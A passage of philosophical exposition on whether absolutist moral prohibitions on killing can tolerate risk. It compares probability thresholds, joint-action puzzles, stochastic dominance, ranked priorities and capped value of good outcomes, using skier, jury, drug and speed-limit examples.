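Smith and Jackson's main objection to thresholds adds another skier, on a different path, who is about to kill ten other people. Suppose each skier has a 4% probability of innocence, independent of the other, and the threshold is 5%. The bystander may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

2p − p² = 0.08 − 0.0016 = 7.84%

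so the theory forbids shooting both. The arithmetic is the same as for the two bank loans that each had a quantile of zero but had a large one together.

This conflicts with Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude cases where doing one act makes the other wrong. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Each cut is then right only if the officer doesn't make the other. The two shots don't affect each other in this way, so the principle applies to them.

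Weighing avoids the problem because the acceptable risk grows with the good at stake. With the weights in the table, each shot counts as 4 units of harm and prevents 10, and the two together count as 8 and prevent 20.

An absolutist could insist that only single acts have to meet the threshold. But suppose the bystander is a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a 7.84% probability of killing an innocent person, so the theory would permit killing the skiers with two bullets but not with one.

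### Keeping a running total

Another option is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Shooting one skier would then use up most of the permitted risk, so shooting the other would be wrong. Huemer argues that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is at most 1 in 20,000. If every conviction carried that much risk, the probability of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,000 convictions.

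It is also unclear whose decisions to count. If each jury counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. If every jury's decisions count, each conviction raises the standard for the next, until juries need near certainty.

Patrick Hawley proposed a rule that removes every option whose risk exceeds the threshold and then picks the best of the rest. In the skier case, it removes shooting both, so the bystander shoots one skier and lets the other kill ten people. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) shows that the rule can also remove every option. For example, a doctor has to treat thirty patients with one of two drugs, and the wrong drug does harm. For each patient, drug A has a 90% chance of being the right one and drug B has a 10% chance.

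The chance that drug A is right for all thirty patients is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone has a 96% chance of harming someone, which exceeds even a 95% threshold. Giving anyone drug B instead makes harm even more likely. The rule therefore forbids everything the doctor can do, although giving everyone drug A is plainly best.

### Rights that belong to individuals

Two years after the original paper, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints such as the one on killing protect individual people. Each skier may object to a risk above 5%, but each faces a risk of only 4%, so the bystander may shoot both, with one bullet or two. No one can object to the combined risk of 7.84%, because no single person bears it. The same reasoning permits criminal courts. They are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but the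 risk to any one person can be small.

Risks to the same person still add up. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three conditions that each need a different drug. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient, each is below the 5% threshold, but the whole treatment has an 11.5% chance of doing harm. One could try to settle whether the treatment is one act or three, but Lee-Stronach expects similar cases to keep coming up.

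Huemer has a more damaging example, with a threshold of 10%. A soldier in a just war can end it in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier can instead bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants. Or the soldier can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent residents, and destroy it.

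| Tactic | Risk to each innocent or possibly innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 | forbidden |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | permissible |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | permissible |

The rule forbids the least harmful tactic but permits one that is certain to kill a million innocent people, because chance decides which million die and each person's risk stays under the limit. Rocket launch licences guard against this by limiting expected casualties among the whole public as well as the risk to each person. An absolutist who added a collective limit would again be pooling risks to different people, so the rule could permit the action against each skier when judged alone but forbid the two actions when judged together.

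### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary by deriving a threshold from stochastic dominance, this time comparing levels of value instead of cost. A dominated option is hard to defend because the alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

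In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. The table's rows list the possible outcomes from worst to best, as an absolutist would rank them, and give the chance that each option turns out at least that well.

| At least as good as | Painting, 50% chance of a promise | Game, 50% | Painting, 49% chance of a promise | Game, 49% |
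|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Painting, with no promise made | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Going to the game, with no promise made | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

If the probability of a promise is 50%, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, so painting dominates and going to the game is wrong. At 49%, the game is more likely to reach the third level, so neither option dominates. Painting reaches that level only if there was a promise, which has probability p, and the game reaches it only if there was none. Painting therefore dominates when p ≥ 1 − p, which means when p is at least 50%.

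The threshold can be lower if other facts are uncertain too. Suppose the team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worse than painting. The condition becomes p ≥ ⅔ × (1 − p), so the threshold falls to 40%.

The result depends on ranking a kept promise above any ordinary pleasure. If keeping the promise avoided a wrong but was otherwise no better than an afternoon of painting, then painting could never be as good as enjoying the game with a clear conscience. Painting would then dominate only if it were certain that the promise had been made.

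A threshold of 50% is very lax for killing, because it lets the bystander shoot a skier who is 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney agrees that a judge should require more certainty than this, and treats the result as a minimum to which absolutists can add stricter principles. If there is a lot of unrelated uncertainty about how good each option is, dominance itself can give a much lower threshold that depends on how serious the violation would be.

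The joint-action problem arises again at the new threshold. If each skier is 40% likely to be innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 64%. Tarsney replies that the threshold applies only to single choices, and that absolutists already judge choices one at a time. They would not permit a lie now even if it were the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. On this view, the bystander may shoot both skiers if each shot is permissible, whatever the combined risk.

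Killing both with one bullet still involves two choices, according to Tarsney, as long as the bystander could have spared either skier. But suppose the only alternatives are a bullet that kills both and no shot at all. There is then one choice, with a 64% risk, and the theory forbids it. So the bystander may kill both skiers with one bullet only if it was also possible to shoot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists have to draw an odd line somewhere in the following series:

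1. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do this, with different people at risk.
3. One person may do it a thousand times in a lifetime.
4. That person may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. The person may make the thousand choices separately but carry them out with one master button.
6. The person may press the master button when it is the only button.
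7. The person may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. The person may press it even after learning the names of the ten.

Anyone who accepts every step permits killing ten people known to be innocent to save 10,000, and so is no longer an absolutist. From the second step on, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is already 99.996%. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is before the sixth step.

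### Ranked priorities and remote possibilities

Critics of absolutism often treat violating a prohibition as infinitely bad. Any chance of a violation then makes an option's average infinitely bad, so a 1% risk and a 90% risk get the same score. Lee-Stronach defends absolutism by instead giving each option two finite scores, one for the higher priority and one for everything else. The second score is used only to break ties on the first.

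In the main example, an official is deciding whether to raise a speed limit. The official thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's death.

| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety score if they are | Expected safety score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

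The official has to keep the limit, because −0.9 is better than −1, however much passengers would enjoy going faster. This rule ranks risky options sensibly, but it allows no risk when a safe option is available. If not killing the innocent is the higher priority, the bystander may not shoot the skier at any p above zero.

Lee-Stronach therefore tells people to ignore any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely one, with the cutoff set at odds of 1 to 99 in the example. Barrington (2022), in *Ignoring the Improbable*, calls this general strategy "discounting". Lee-Stronach's rule excludes the 0.1% chance of careless pedestrians, so raising the limit has a safety score of 0 and becomes the better option.

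Lee-Stronach argues that the right odds are those that work best as a policy, judged by the same ranking of priorities. They depend on the stakes, the information available and the time there is to decide. This is a principled reason for having a threshold, but it is less convincing in the example, because the official has already worked out that raising the limit is worse for safety. Like a quantile, the threshold leaves out the rare outcome that does nearly all the harm.

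With two skiers, the verdict depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Set the threshold at odds of 1 to 19, which correspond to a 5% probability, and suppose again that each skier is 4% likely to be innocent. The chance that both are guilty is 92.16%, and the chance that only the first is innocent is 3.84%. The odds of the second possibility against the first are 1 to 24, so the bystander ignores it. The bystander also ignores the other ways for a skier to be innocent, and may shoot both. But if the only possibilities are "both guilty" and "at least one innocent", the odds of the latter are about 1 to 12, and the bystander has to take the risk into account.

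Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory must specify whether what matters is the risk to particular people or the risk of wronging someone, whoever it turns out to be. Specifying this removes the contradiction, but the advice can still be bad. With a hundred such skiers, any particular combination that includes an innocent one is at least 24 times less likely than "all guilty". A bystander who treats each combination as a separate possibility would ignore every one that includes an innocent skier and shoot all hundred, even though the chance that all of them are guilty is only 1.7%.

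### Limiting how much good can count

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, later concedes that absolutists cannot rely on a fixed limit applied only to the act itself. No such theory can meet all four of these conditions together: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to violate the prohibition, and treat the same conduct alike whether it is described as one act or several. It also gives no guidance when every option exceeds the limit. If the bystander must choose between a 6% and a 90% chance of killing an innocent person, a 5% threshold forbids both and doesn't favour the safer one.

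Ranked priorities avoid these problems, and so does limiting how much good results can count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Nobody may then knowingly kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save, but a risk of up to 10% of killing one can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake.

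To apply this to the skiers, suppose that saving n lives is worth 100 × n / (n + 10), one of many formulas that never reach 100. Each skier again has a 4% chance of being innocent.

| Choice | Value of lives saved | Expected cost of killing the innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Shoot both | 66.7 | 80 | −13.3 |

The bystander should shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, because whether it is right to shoot either skier depends on what happens to the other. Once the bystander has saved one group, saving the other is worth only 16.7. The ceiling also makes the theory extremely averse to risk when many lives are at stake. Under this formula, saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving a million.

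Lee-Stronach acknowledges the need to explain why one person's benefit should count for less because others benefit too. Lee-Stronach proposes that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong, so happiness gained by torturing a child may have little or no moral value. This may explain why good results count for less when they come from wrongdoing, but it doesn't obviously explain why ten people's lives should count for less because the bystander has already saved ten others.

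Huemer sees no evidence that favours absolutism over a moderate view, on which only extreme circumstances justify violating someone's rights. Tarsney thinks that weighing violations by their probability gives up most of what was distinctive about such moral theories. According to the encyclopedia, some defenders of these theories also reject weighing because it scores each outcome without regard to how likely the alternatives were. A reckless act that luckily hurts nobody then counts the same as a safe one. These defenders can reply that the reckless person still wronged someone by putting them at risk.
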